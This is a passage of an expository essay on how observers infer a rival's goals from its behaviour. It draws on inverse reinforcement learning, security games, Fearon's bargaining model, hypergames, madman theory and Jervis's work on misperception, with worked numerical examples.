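The argument also needs the true pair to be more complicated than the silly ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, and give arguments but no proof. A realistic account of a person has to specify every bias and its strength, including why an irrelevant number seems to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. People also disagree, between cultures and within them, about which behaviour is rational.

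One technical objection is that program length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the true pair is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and limit their claim to languages in which the simple additions above are short. That seems fair, since almost any practical language qualifies.

How much this result matters depends on why the observer wants to know the goal. All the fitting pairs predict the same behaviour, so an observer who already had the whole policy would not need the true pair to make predictions. A machine that is supposed to help the person does need it, because helping with the reversed goal would work against them. A government watching a rival has seen only a handful of choices and wants to know the goal so that it can predict the rival's behaviour in new situations. It can reject the first three pairs on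 practical grounds, because "he does whatever he does" is no use for prediction. The reversed pair is harder to reject because it makes the same predictions as the true pair everywhere. The difference would appear if the rival became more competent. An incompetent leader who wants peace and an expert who wants war might behave identically today, but better advisers would push them in opposite directions.

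### Inverse reinforcement learning

Computer scientists have built a whole field around inferring goals. Inverse reinforcement learning means computing the reward function that would explain an agent's observed behaviour. Researchers have used it to study animals and to teach machines tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to describe. Every method needs an assumed planner, and as Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain, most use one of three:

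- Optimality: the actor always takes a best available act.
- Boltzmann rationality: the actor follows the logit rule over a sequence of decisions. The probability of an act is proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the total reward the actor can expect after the act if it behaves optimally from then on, and β sets how reliably it picks the better option.
- Maximal causal entropy: the actor trades off reward against keeping its behaviour varied.

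Nobody believes that people follow any of these planning models exactly, so Skalse and Abate asked how wrong the assumed model can be before the inferred goal is wrong too. Because they assumed unlimited data, their results concern misspecification (an error in a model's assumptions) rather than a shortage of observations.

The optimality assumption tolerates no error, but the Boltzmann assumption is much more robust. If the observer only wants to know which policy would be best by the actor's own goals, the Boltzmann model gets this right for any actor that tries every act occasionally and takes the best acts most often, whatever the pattern of its other mistakes. To predict what a rival will do once its favourite plan is blocked, the observer also needs the rival's full ranking of the inferior policies. The model gets that ranking right only if the rival's mistakes follow the Boltzmann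 formula, although the observer can still be wrong about β, the formula's rationality parameter.

None of the three models is reliable if the observer is wrong about how the environment responds to the actor's choices, or about the discount rate, which is how much less the actor values a reward for each period it has to wait. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the distance between the inferred and true goals on a scale where 0 means that they rank all policies identically and 1 means that the rankings are exactly reversed. They proved that if the observer is wrong by any amount about either the discount rate or the environment, no standard model can guarantee a distance below 0.5. In 2022 they had thought that a small error of this kind would presumably produce a similar goal, but had left the question open.

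A small error about a government's patience can make an observer think it dislikes something it likes. Suppose a government refuses a deal that would bring it 900 and some prestige now but cost it 1,000 next year. An observer knows the two sums but not how much the government values the prestige. The observer assumes that the government values next year's payoffs at 0.9 of this year's, so the 900 and the 1,000 cancel out, and concludes from the refusal that the government dislikes this sort of prestige. In fact the government's figure is 0.91 and it values the prestige at 5. It liked the prestige but refused the deal because the total was worth 905 − 910 = −5 to it. The small error about patience leads to the wrong conclusion because the large sums nearly cancel. Patience also matters in simpler cases, since a rival that leaves a province alone may not want it or may be waiting.

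Small errors in recording behaviour can be just as harmful. Skalse and Abate proved that for any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with goals, including the Boltzmann model, an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy can lead to an error close to 1 in the inferred goals. The reason is easiest to see when the actor is nearly indifferent. Under the logit rule, someone who prefers tea to coffee by 0.02 chooses tea about 50.5 per cent of the time, and someone with the opposite preference chooses it about 49.5 per cent. An observer whose records are off by slightly more than a percentage point can get the preference backwards.

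These theorems are about guarantees, so they describe the worst case. An actor with a strong preference for tea would be much harder to misread. Skalse and Abate note that some of the results may not apply if the observer can rule out some kinds of goal in advance. But the observer's conclusions then depend on having ruled out the right ones.

The problem also arises in experiments with people, not only in worst cases. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (De Nittis and Trovò, 2018) surveys research on games in which a defender spreads limited guards over many targets and an attacker, having seen the plan, picks one to attack. One model scores each target as a weighted sum of its chance of being guarded, the reward for a successful attack and the penalty for failure. When researchers fitted the weights to human players' choices, the weight on guarding was positive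 in every experiment. Taken literally, this means that guarding made a target more attractive to the players, even though they had attacked targets with moderate to very low protection and avoided the best-guarded ones.

The fault was in the assumed planner. The model treated each extra percentage point of protection as equally important, whereas the players seemed to underrate low and moderate risks and overrate high ones. The researchers replaced the stated probability p with a perceived one,

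f(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

where δ and γ are fitted to the data. If δ is 1 and γ is 2, for example, a 30 per cent chance of meeting a guard feels like about 16 per cent, and an 80 per cent chance feels like 94. A ranger who took the original weights at face value might have tried to lure poachers with extra patrols.

### What mistakes reveal

An outsider can learn more about an actor's goals when the actor makes graded mistakes, choosing slightly worse options fairly often and terrible ones rarely, than when it is perfectly rational. The pattern of mistakes shows how the actor ranks the options it usually rejects, whereas a perfectly rational actor shows only its favourite option.

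Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, give an example in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The follower has one option worth 1 to him and another worth 0.9, whatever the leader does. The leader's payoffs are as follows.

| | Follower takes the option worth 0.9 | Follower takes the option worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's policy A | 100 | 0.9 |
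| Leader's policy B | −99 | 1.1 |

A perfectly rational follower always takes the option worth 1, so the leader should choose B and collect 1.1. She learns that he likes the other option less, but not whether the gap is 0.1 or 0.9. If he instead follows the logit rule with a rationality parameter λ of 8 (Wu and colleagues report a range of 4 to 16 from experiments on people), he takes the worse option about 31 per cent of the time. The leader would then lose about 30 on average by choosing B and gain about 32 by choosing A.

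She can also use his mistakes to work out how large the gap is. She divides the higher frequency by the lower, takes the natural logarithm and divides by λ: ln(0.69 / 0.31) / 8 = 0.1. If she wrongly thought λ was 4, she would put the gap at 0.2, but she would still rank the options correctly.

Wu and colleagues show that, in general, a leader with m possible actions who can see the exact probability of each of the follower's responses can work out his preferences among his own options with m well-chosen strategies, however many options he has. Usually she sees only one act at a time and has to estimate the probabilities. The number of observations she needs then grows in proportion to m × log(mn/δ) / (ρε²), where n is the number of options the follower has, δ is the accepted chance of failure, ε is the accepted error and ρ is the probability of his rarest response. As the follower approaches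 perfect rationality, ρ approaches zero and the number of observations needed grows without limit. The preferences of a follower who chooses almost at random are also hard to infer, because he picks good and bad options about equally often.

The method cannot reveal how much the follower likes or dislikes the leader's move in itself, because his responses depend only on the differences between his own options. By analogy, a rival's reaction to sanctions may show which countermeasure it prefers without showing how much the sanctions hurt.

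Wu and colleagues tested their method on randomly generated games, typically with ten actions on each side and five games per setting. Error fell with more observations, but more slowly when followers were more rational, as the theory predicts. However, the main tests used simulated followers that obeyed the logit rule, and the comparison of games of different sizes used ten million observations per game, far more than the number of crises any government will see. The finding is most useful where an adversary acts often, as poachers and online attackers do. For rare decisions such as wars, it supports the more modest conclusion that a rival's second-best choices and near misses deserve as much study as its successes.

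### When the actor knows it is being watched

Researchers have several replies to pessimism about inferring goals. Each adds something but also has a weakness that an actor can exploit if it knows it is being studied.

Watching an actor in varied situations helps to separate goals that would lead to the same act. If the rangers' vehicles break down and the poacher moves to the ridge that night, then risk had probably kept him by the river. Armstrong and Mindermann cite the stronger result that watching a perfectly rational actor in every possible environment would determine its reward function, apart from harmless changes of scale. They add that variety does not help if the actor's rationality is also unknown, because the silly pairs fit its behaviour in every environment. A watched actor can also defeat this method, and may lose nothing by doing so, if it behaves innocently in every situation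 it expects the observer to see and saves its real aim for one that has not arisen yet.

An observer who can intervene can create the most informative situation instead of waiting for it, as the leader does in the work by Wu and colleagues when she chooses which strategies to try. De Nittis and Trovò describe a result on security games in which the defender can learn an attacker's preferences from responses to only three patrol plans, assuming the attacker does not adapt. But in the experiments they survey, players tended to attack targets similar to those they had just attacked successfully and to avoid targets similar to those where they had just failed.

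A clever actor may also adapt in order to mislead. Suppose the rangers leave the ridge unguarded for a week as a test. The poacher could earn 100 a night there instead of 54 by the river. If he stays by the river, he gives up 46 a night but may persuade the rangers that the ridge doesn't interest him. If they then leave it unguarded for the rest of the season, he can earn the extra 46 a night there and recover what he gave up after another week. An intervention is therefore most informative when the actor would lose more by faking a response than it could gain later. Albrecht and Stone note that some actors model whoever is observing them, and that an actor may randomise on purpose. If the poacher chose a 69–31 split to keep the rangers guessing, his behaviour would look just like the graded mistakes of a man with a mild preference.

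Private documents can record beliefs as well as goals. If the ranger found a notebook with the poacher's estimates of the patrol risk, she could work out much more about his values from where he sets his snares. But an actor that expects spies can avoid keeping records or write false ones. In 1943 British intelligence planted forged letters on a corpse and left it in the sea off the Spanish coast to persuade Germany that the Allies would land in Greece and Sardinia instead of Sicily.

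The last reply is that people judge each other's goals every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like, and that nobody could have learned these assumptions from observation alone. Among humans, a shared psychology is a reasonable starting assumption. It rules out the possibility that the poacher hates everything he does, and it suggests that fear, fatigue and pride will affect him much as they affect the ranger.

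An observer can assume that a rival thinks in broadly human ways without assuming that it wants the same things as the observer. Mirror-imaging goes wrong when the observer infers the second assumption from the first. Even the first is less reliable across cultures. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. An actor that understands the observer's assumptions can also exploit them, for example by faking anger or reluctance.

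### Acting without knowing the goal

An observer who can't identify a rival's goals may still be able to act well, because some errors about goals matter much more than others. *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (Perrault, Wilder and colleagues, 2019) describes a defender with one guard and three targets that she values equally. The attacker values them at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The defender's best plan is to guard each of the first two half the time and never guard the third. If she estimates his values at 0.5, 0.5 and 0, she makes the same plan, even though she thinks he doesn't value the third target at all. If she estimates them at 0.39, 0.39 and 0.22, she is much closer to the truth but wastes some of the guard's time on the third target.

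Perrault and colleagues found the same pattern in data from human players. Models trained only to predict attacks scored 2 to 20 per cent better on a standard measure of prediction error than models trained to produce a good defence, but they led to worse defences. So an observer often needs to know only the part of an actor's goals that would change the observer's own decision.

The observer can also prepare for an opponent that wants whatever hurts most. Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries with Incentives*, measured how this affects accuracy in programs that sort small photographs into ten classes while an opponent subtly alters the images. They trained one program to resist an opponent that gains from any mistake. It classified 45.5 per cent of images correctly against that opponent, and an average of 69.9 per cent against opponents that wanted only one particular mistake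 for each class. With no opponent it classified 79.8 per cent correctly, 13.3 percentage points below the 93.1 per cent achieved by a program that was not trained to resist attacks.

Ehrenberg and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the defender lists the opponent's plausible goals and trains against all of them. A short list preserves more accuracy on unaltered images but may leave out the opponent's real goal. In their experiments, leaving it out caused real but often manageable damage. The same mistake could do much more harm when a government makes it about a rival than it does with photographs.

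## What happens to strategy when the rival's goals are misjudged?

Suppose State R has lost its first attack on the province and is preparing a second. Its neighbour can afford one new measure. It could buy missiles that would make another defeat far more damaging for R, or it could show R's generals around its fortifications to convince them that they would probably lose. Either measure might prevent the attack or achieve nothing, depending on why R attacked the first time.

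### Matching the policy to the rival

The missiles raise L, R's loss in a defeat, from 60 to 100. If R attacked because it values the province at 200, and it puts its chance of success at 0.3, a new attack is worth 60 − 70 = −10, so R does not attack again. If R values the province at only 40 but puts its chance of success at 0.8, a new attack is still worth 32 − 20 = +12. Because R then thinks defeat is unlikely, raising L has little effect on its decision, and the neighbour would have to raise L above 160 to deter it.

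The tour of the fortifications has the opposite effect. As before, convincing proof that the chance of success is only 0.3 stops the optimist but not an R that values the province at 200.

R may instead have attacked because it thought doing nothing would be even worse, at −50. If R fears an invasion, for example, the neighbour may need to reassure it, perhaps with a nonaggression treaty. The first number in each cell of the table is the value of attacking, and the second is the value of doing nothing.

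| | R values the province at 200 | R is optimistic | R fears inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new policy | +18, 0: attacks | +20, 0: attacks | −30, −50: attacks |
| Raise L to 100 | −10, 0: stays at home | +12, 0: attacks | −58, −50: stays at home |
| Prove that p is 0.3 | +18, 0: attacks | −30, 0: stays at home | −30, −50: attacks |
| Remove the fear | +18, 0: attacks | +20, 0: attacks | −30, 0: stays at home |

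A richer neighbour could buy the missiles and also arrange the tour, which would stop both the optimist and the R that badly wants the province. But some measures work against each other. A frightened R may see the missiles as preparation for an invasion. If they lower the value of doing nothing from −50 to −70, attacking at −58 becomes the better option again, and the missiles provoke the attack they were meant to prevent. International relations scholars call this the security dilemma, in which steps that make one state safer can make another less safe.

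None of these policies is reliable if R's choice rule failed. A commander who crossed the border without orders, for example, was not weighing L against V. The neighbour then needs measures that still help when R decides badly, such as a buffer zone, a direct telephone line between the capitals or a stronger defence. A stronger defence also helps against a calculating R. If it cuts R's chance of success to 0.2, and R knows this, even an attack for a prize worth 200 has an expected value of 40 − 48 = −8.

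One wrong diagnosis can also lead to another. The missiles only make an outcome worse for R that an optimistic R does not expect, so R may attack even if the neighbour buys them. The neighbour may then wrongly conclude that nothing can deter R.

### Demanding too much

A government can also cause a war by misjudging how much a rival will concede. Fearon showed how with a bargaining model. Two states, A and B, want the same territory. A demands a share between 0 and 1, and B either accepts or fights a war in which the winner takes everything. Each side's cost of fighting is measured as a fraction of the territory's value to that side. Suppose A would win with probability 0.5, and call B's cost c. War is then worth 0.5 − c to B, so B accepts any division that gives A at most 0.5 + c.

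A believes that B's cost of war, c, is 0.3 and demands 0.8, which would leave B with 0.2. But c is really 0.05, so war is worth 0.45 to B, and B fights. If A's cost is 0.1, war is worth only 0.4 to A, so both sides would have done better than war with any share for A between 0.4 and 0.55. An even split would have left A better off by 0.1 and B by 0.05.

A can misjudge c even if it assesses B's forces correctly, because c is the cost of war to B as a fraction of the territory's value to B. A war that costs B 30 has a c of 0.3 if the territory is worth 100 to B, and 0.05 if it is worth 600. A could therefore blunder into a war because it did not realise how much B cared about the territory.

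This can happen even if A is not overconfident. Suppose A thinks B's cost c is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.05. Demanding 0.55 is safe. Demanding 0.8 gives A an even chance of getting 0.8 and an even chance of a war worth 0.4, which averages 0.6. A should therefore demand 0.8, although half the time this leads to a war that both sides would have given something up to avoid. The larger demand is better on average whenever A puts the probability of the higher cost above 0.375. Fearon proved more generally that if A cannot find out B's cost, and A's own costs are not too large, A's best demand usually carries some risk of war.

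In *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to this argument, Erik Gartzke accepts that such uncertainty is necessary for war but denies that it is sufficient. He compares explaining why a particular crisis ended in war to explaining why a coin came up heads. The example supports this view, since A makes the same demand whichever B it faces. A government can still use the model to see what would make war more or less likely, even if the model cannot explain why one crisis ended in war and another did not.

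The model also assumes that a compromise is possible. That assumption could fail if a leader likes gambling with his country's future, or if the prize cannot be divided. Fearon doubts that either is common, though he mentions Hitler as a possible gambler. Even when governments argue over something like a throne, they can usually add money or other issues to the bargain.

A more common obstacle is disagreement about who would win. If A thinks its chance is 0.9, it will not settle for less than 0.8, while a B that thinks A's chance is 0.5 will concede at most 0.55. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, but the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. According to Fearon, Japan would probably have compromised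 if Russia had been willing to, but the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of Japanese troops. Proving such claims is also risky, because a state that reveals its strengths may show a rival how to get round them.

### Why B cannot simply announce its resolve

A could avoid the war by asking B how much it was willing to suffer, if it could trust the answer. But suppose A cut its demand from 0.8 to 0.55 whenever B claimed that its cost of war was 0.05. If B's real cost were 0.3, it would still claim 0.05, to keep 0.45 of the territory instead of 0.2. A would learn nothing from the claim, because B would make it at either cost. Fearon shows that when B can make any claim without penalty, A's demand and the risk of war are generally the same as if B had kept quiet.

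In the crisis of July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The Germans had a reasonable argument for ignoring it, since Russia would have given the same warning if it had been bluffing.

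B can back up its claim with an act whose risks or burdens might deter a bluffer, such as mobilising troops, signing an alliance or making a public promise that its leader would be punished for breaking. Mobilisation is informative because it creates a real danger of war, which a less resolute B fears more. So B may have to make war more likely to show A how much it cares.

### When the right answer is not on the list

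The economist John Harsanyi gave game theorists a standard way to handle uncertainty about a rival's goals. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players* (1967–68), he treated each player's private information, called its type, as a card dealt at the start of the game that only that player sees. In the standard version, everyone knows which cards are in the deck and how likely each one is, and players revise their estimates of the others' cards as they watch them act.

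In the bargaining example, B's cost is either 0.3 or 0.05, and A initially thinks the two equally likely. Suppose the resolute B, whose cost is 0.05, mobilises its army 80 per cent of the time and the less resolute B 20 per cent of the time. If A sees B mobilise, it uses Bayes' rule (the formula for updating a probability on new evidence) to raise its probability that B is resolute from 0.5 to 0.8. The probability that B's cost is 0.3 falls to 0.2, below the 0.375 needed to make the gamble worthwhile. A therefore demands 0.55, and there is no war.

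The method works less well if the rival's real type is not among those considered. Suppose State R's neighbour is sure that R values the province at 40 and considers only two types, a cautious R that puts its chance of success at 0.3 and an optimistic R that puts it at 0.8. The first attack rules out the cautious type, so the neighbour correctly applies Bayes' rule and becomes certain that R is an optimist. The neighbour shows R's generals around the fortifications, and they go home convinced that their chance is 0.3. But R values the province at 200, so it attacks again. Neither type the neighbour considered would have done so, and the neighbour can't use Bayes' rule to update its beliefs because that would mean dividing by zero.

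Many applied models assume that the defender knows what the attacker wants. In *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity*, Collins, Xu and Brown (2024) reviewed 80 technical papers on defending computer networks. They found that the usual solution, an equilibrium, requires the defender to know the attacker's capabilities and preferences, which real defenders seldom do. As far as they know, practitioners hardly use these models. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) criticize research on spam filters and fraud detectors on similar grounds, because much of it assumes that each side knows the other's payoffs even though attackers try to hide information. They prefer adversarial risk analysis, in which the defender assigns probabilities to the attacker's goals and beliefs without assuming that the attacker shares those probabilities.

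### Playing different games

Harsanyi's players may be unsure of a rival's goals, but they agree on what those goals could be and how likely each one is. Peter Bennett, an operational researcher, dropped this assumption in *Toward a Theory of Hypergames* (1977). In a hypergame, each side plays the game it thinks it is in and may not realise that the other sees a different one. They may disagree about each other's goals, which moves are available, or even who is playing. Bennett and Malcolm Dando later applied the idea to the fall of France in 1940, when Germany's main thrust came through the Ardennes, a route that French planners had largely discounted.

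An example shows how a mistake about goals alone can do damage. R and its neighbour each decide whether to arm or hold back. Each ranks the four outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), and each would most like both to hold back. But the neighbour thinks R would most like to be the only one to arm. In each cell, the first number is the neighbour's ranking and the second is what it believes R's ranking is. R's real ranking is in brackets where it differs.

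| | R holds back | R arms |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour holds back | 4, 3 (really 4) | 1, 4 (really 3) |
| Neighbour arms | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The neighbour thinks R does better by arming whatever the neighbour does, since R would get 4 rather than 3 if the neighbour stayed unarmed, and 2 rather than 1 if it armed. The neighbour therefore expects R to arm, and arms too, because 2 is better than 1. R makes the same mistake about the neighbour and arms for the same reason. Both end up with 2 when both could have had 4. Each side chose sensibly given what it believed, and can now point to the other's weapons as evidence that it was right.

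Correcting the mistake would make peace possible but would not guarantee it. Even if R and its neighbour knew each other's real rankings, either would still arm if it expected the other to. If only one side discovers the misunderstanding, it could visibly hold back and hope for the same in return, or it could exploit the other's mistaken belief.

Hypergames and Harsanyi's games differ partly in presentation. A theorist who knows how both sides see the situation can rewrite the example as a game of types in which each side gives the other's real type a probability of zero. The hypergame makes the mistake easier to see, but the theorist still has to know the real goals to write it down. The neighbour could not have drawn the table above, because it did not know the numbers in brackets.

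### Why a false model can survive

Governments may never learn from experience what their rivals want. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (1993), by Drew Fudenberg and David Levine, explains why. In such an equilibrium, each player does what is best given its beliefs about how the others will act, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. The players may still be wrong about what would happen in situations that never arise. The paper deals with beliefs about behaviour, not goals, but a government that misjudges a rival's goals can easily form false beliefs about what the rival would do.

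Suppose R's neighbour keeps a garrison on an island at a cost of 10 a year. The neighbour thinks there is an even chance that R wants the island and would seize it as soon as the garrison left, a loss of 60. The expected loss of 30 is greater than 10, so the garrison stays. In fact R has no interest in the island. Officials may say the garrison is working because R does not invade, but the lack of an invasion is just as consistent with R never having wanted the island.

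The neighbour could find out whether R is harmless by withdrawing the garrison for a year. By its own estimate, this would cost 30 − 10 = 20 on average. It would also have an even chance of learning that R is harmless and saving 10 a year from then on. That averages 5 a year, so the test would pay for itself after another four years. But if losing the island would cost 600 instead of 60, the test would cost 290 on average and take another 58 years to pay for itself. A careful government may therefore keep a false belief for generations, especially when the stakes are high.

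A government usually discovers that it has been too trusting sooner than it discovers that it has been too suspicious. If R wants the island and the neighbour leaves it undefended, the neighbour learns of its mistake when R's troops land. An overly suspicious government takes precautions, so it never sees what the rival would have done without them. A government that learns only from events may therefore correct unwarranted trust more often than unwarranted suspicion, and come to overestimate hostility on average. It may be able to reduce this bias with small tests, such as withdrawing part of the garrison, as long as a hostile R would not wait for the rest to leave.

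### The advantages of seeming mad

A rival may be misjudged by accident or because it lies about its resolve. A leader may also try to appear irrational on purpose. In the bargaining model, if B's cost of war is 0.3, B can expect to keep only 0.2 of the territory. If B convinces A that it does not mind the costs of war at all, A cannot get more than 0.5 without a fight, so B keeps half.

A threat may be more believable when it comes from a leader who seems irrational. Daniel Ellsberg, an American nuclear strategist, discussed this idea in a 1959 lecture called "The Political Uses of Madness", and the economist Thomas Schelling did so in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). An article from the MIT Center for International Studies illustrates it with two cars in a game of chicken. The driver of the smaller car would normally swerve, because he would come off worse in a crash. If he is too drunk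 to weigh the risk, the other driver has to swerve instead. Similarly, few people would believe a sane leader who threatened nuclear war over a minor dispute, because carrying out the threat would ruin him too, but they might believe a leader who seemed not to care.

According to Fortune (2026), what became known as madman theory began as an explanation for strange behaviour, and some leaders later adopted it as a strategy. Richard Nixon, the best-known example, reportedly used the term to describe how he would force North Vietnam to give in. In October 1969 he secretly put American nuclear forces on alert and sent armed bombers towards the Soviet Union, hoping that Moscow would put pressure on North Vietnam. In All Rise News' *'Madman Theory' Fallacy*, the legal scholar Jamie Rowen calls this a failed gambit.

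In an April 2026 interview with Chakraborty in *Is Trump practising the madman theory?*, the political scientist Roseanne McManus distinguished two ways a leader can seem mad, extremism and unpredictability. An extreme leader seems insensitive to the consequences of war, while an unpredictable one might do anything. In the basic model, extremism means unusual values and unpredictability means an unreliable choice rule. In *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (2019), McManus argued that a leader gains most by appearing to have extreme preferences about a particular issue while still calculating rationally.

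The distinction between extreme and erratic leaders matters because a threat works only if the target believes that the leader will attack if it refuses and will not attack if it gives in. Suppose R demands a harbour worth 20 from its neighbour and threatens an attack in which the neighbour would lose 60. The neighbour puts the chance of an attack at 0.5 if it refuses. If R is extreme but keeps its word, the neighbour loses 30 on average by refusing and 20 by conceding, so it should concede. If R is so erratic that it would still attack 30 per cent of the time after getting the harbour, the neighbour loses 20 + 18 = 38 on average by conceding, so it should refuse. This is a commitment problem, which Fearon identifies as a separate cause of war. Two states may miss a settlement that both would prefer because at least one of them cannot be trusted to keep it.

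### Does the madman strategy work?

The first large statistical test of whether seeming mad helps leaders found more harm than benefit. McManus (2019), in *Crazy Like a Fox?*, used news reports to measure leaders' reputations for madness, then examined how they fared in general deterrence, which means discouraging challenges before a crisis starts, and in crisis bargaining. A reputation for madness hurt general deterrence and sometimes hurt crisis bargaining, although it could help in crises under certain conditions. Her analysis suggests that the harm comes from a commitment problem like the one over the harbour. The study cannot isolate the effect of the reputation as an experiment could, because leaders who seem mad may differ from others in many ways, and news reports may not match what foreign governments privately think.

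*Madman or Mad Genius?* (Schwartz, 2023) reports more positive results from five survey experiments. Perceived madness gave a leader a limited advantage in bargaining with foreign adversaries, but it also brought significant disadvantages at home, which could cancel out the advantage. The size of the foreign advantage is uncertain because survey respondents do not risk a war by standing firm. The domestic finding adds something that a model of two unified states leaves out, which is that a leader has to look dangerous to a rival while his own public is watching.

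A leader who pretends to be mad also has to keep up the act. McManus told Chakraborty that Nixon was too inconsistent for others to believe him, and that he was the Soviets' favourite American president to work with. Vladimir Putin gained a reputation for madness after he invaded Ukraine, but she thinks it faded somewhat when he did not use nuclear weapons. She considers Kim Jong Un's reputation stronger because he has combined extreme threats with startling acts, including the killing of his uncle and brother. A leader who is only pretending eventually has to either do something he would rather avoid or let people see that he was bluffing.

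Cambridge University Press' *Crossref Citations* lists studies from 2025 and 2026 that extend the subject to economic sanctions, face-to-face diplomacy and purges in autocracies. Donald Trump's second term has provided new cases, but they are hard to interpret. Responsible Statecraft reports that the European Union, Vietnam and Israel offered to lower trade barriers in return for relief from his tariffs, and that Britain made limited concessions. Those governments may have thought him reckless, but a predictable president with the same tariffs could have won concessions too, because losing access to the American market is expensive.

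The war with Iran is just as ambiguous. In April 2026 Trump threatened to destroy "a whole civilisation" and then announced a two-week ceasefire. The threat may have helped bring about the ceasefire, but Chakraborty describes Trump as backing down while Iran remained defiant. By August, the Washington Examiner's *Trump walks a fine line between madness and the madman theory* (2026) described a pattern in which each claim of impending peace was followed by more fighting. Even if the threat helped in April, it did not produce a lasting settlement.

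## Why do governments misjudge what rivals want?

Some leaders feign madness so that rivals will misjudge them, but governments also misjudge rivals who aren't pretending. The mistakes often begin with how officials interpret ordinary evidence, a subject researchers have studied less than one might expect. *From the Mind to the Feet* (Kuznar, Astorino-Courtois and Canna, 2011) collects essays written for American defence and intelligence officials about adversaries' intentions. In the foreword, Hriar Cabayan, a Pentagon official, wrote that nearly everyone in the field thought intent was essential, but that there was no coherent body of research on it.

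### Officials see what they expect to see

Much of the existing work builds on *Hypotheses on Misperception*, a short article by the political scientist Robert Jervis (1968). His basic hypothesis is that people fit new information into the beliefs they already hold. He cites an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman briefly showed participants a series of playing cards, some in the wrong colour, such as a red spade. Participants took longer to recognise the trick cards than the normal ones, and at first they sometimes mistook them for normal cards. Once they had identified one trick card, they spotted others much faster.

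Officials can have good reason to be slow to change their minds. Evidence about a foreign government almost always supports more than one interpretation, and a ministry that revised its view of a rival with every report would never settle on a policy. Jervis also warns against inferring good judgement from a good result. Winston Churchill was right about Hitler when Neville Chamberlain was wrong, but both men fitted ambiguous evidence to the views they already held.

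People also tend to overlook that evidence for their own theory may support another theory equally well. In 1940 the British and Norwegians detected German ships heading towards Norway. They expected a breakout into the Atlantic and took the ships' course as confirmation, but the early part of the course was the same for an invasion, and the invasion surprised them.

Jervis thought that misperceptions also lean in particular directions:

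- Governments tend to see other states as more hostile than they are.
- They see a rival's behaviour as more centralised, disciplined and coordinated than it is.
- When a rival does what they want, they credit their own influence. When it harms them, they blame its motives.
- When they have nothing to hide, they assume that the rival can see they mean well.

Outsiders see a government's decision but not the internal quarrel that produced it, so they tend to mistake a muddle for a plan. In the late 1880s, for example, American and German agents in Samoa behaved provocatively during a dispute over the islands. Each government tended to assume that its own agents were obeying instructions and that the other side's were carrying out official policy, so both became more suspicious.

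The claim that governments overestimate hostility rests on Jervis's impression that false alarms outnumber cases of misplaced trust, not on a count. He adds that correcting for this bias would not always help a government. If wrongly trusting a rival does ten times as much harm as wrongly suspecting it, precautions are worthwhile whenever the chance of hostility is above one in eleven. A government can therefore sensibly prepare for an attack it thinks unlikely, but it makes a mistake if it treats those preparations as evidence that the rival is hostile.

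### How a threat looks from the other side

In *Deterrence and Perception*, an article from the early 1980s, Jervis argues that governments seldom try to work out how their actions look to a rival. He gives two examples involving President Theodore Roosevelt. In 1907–08, Roosevelt exaggerated the tension between the United States and Japan, hoping that Britain would restrain the Japanese. British officials decided that the Americans needed a warning more than the Japanese did. Roosevelt also said he would send troops to Cuba if the factions fighting there raided American property. Both factions thought an American intervention would help them, so they began harassing Americans and their property.

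In Vietnam, American officials worked hard to make their threats believable. But they underestimated how much the North valued reunification, and so missed the larger problem that North Vietnam was willing to fight the war they were threatening. In the State R example, this is like a neighbour convincing R that it will impose a loss of 100, when R wants the province enough to risk 300.

Jervis nevertheless thinks errors about what a rival values are probably a less important cause of failed deterrence than errors about whether a threat is credible. He admits the evidence is thin, and the two kinds of error are often hard to separate. Hitler expected Britain to fight in September 1939 but doubted it would keep fighting after Poland fell. He misjudged the credibility of Britain's threat because he misjudged what British leaders cared about.

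### What leaders notice and what intelligence services count

Officials have far more information than they can use, so their beliefs depend partly on what they choose to look at. Yarhi-Milo compared three explanations of that choice in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013).

- The capabilities thesis: observers judge a rival's intentions by its military power, and a build-up makes it look more hostile.
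- The behaviour thesis: observers look for costly actions, such as invading a country, withdrawing from one or signing an arms treaty, and ignore cheap talk.
- The selective attention thesis, which is her own: leaders look for evidence that fits their theories, and for vivid evidence such as impressions from personal meetings. Intelligence services rely on what they know best, which is usually the rival's weapons.

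She reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials. For each official or agency, she asked whether they saw the rival as expansionist, opportunistic or content with the status quo. She then checked whether their views changed when each thesis predicted they would, and what reasons they gave.

| | Leaders and advisers | Intelligence assessments |
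|---|---|---|
| United States on the Soviet Union, 1977–80 | Brzezinski saw expansionism from 1978, and Carter from the invasion of Afghanistan. Vance saw opportunism throughout. | Agencies disagreed about intentions, but all reasoned from Soviet military strength. |
| United States on the Soviet Union, 1985–88 | Reagan and Shultz came to trust Gorbachev. Weinberger did not change his view. | Agencies reasoned from military strength and treated Gorbachev's initiatives as tactics. |
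| Britain on Germany, 1934–39 | Vansittart saw expansionism by 1934. Chamberlain thought Hitler's aims were limited until March 1939. | The Chiefs of Staff reasoned from the pace of German rearmament. |

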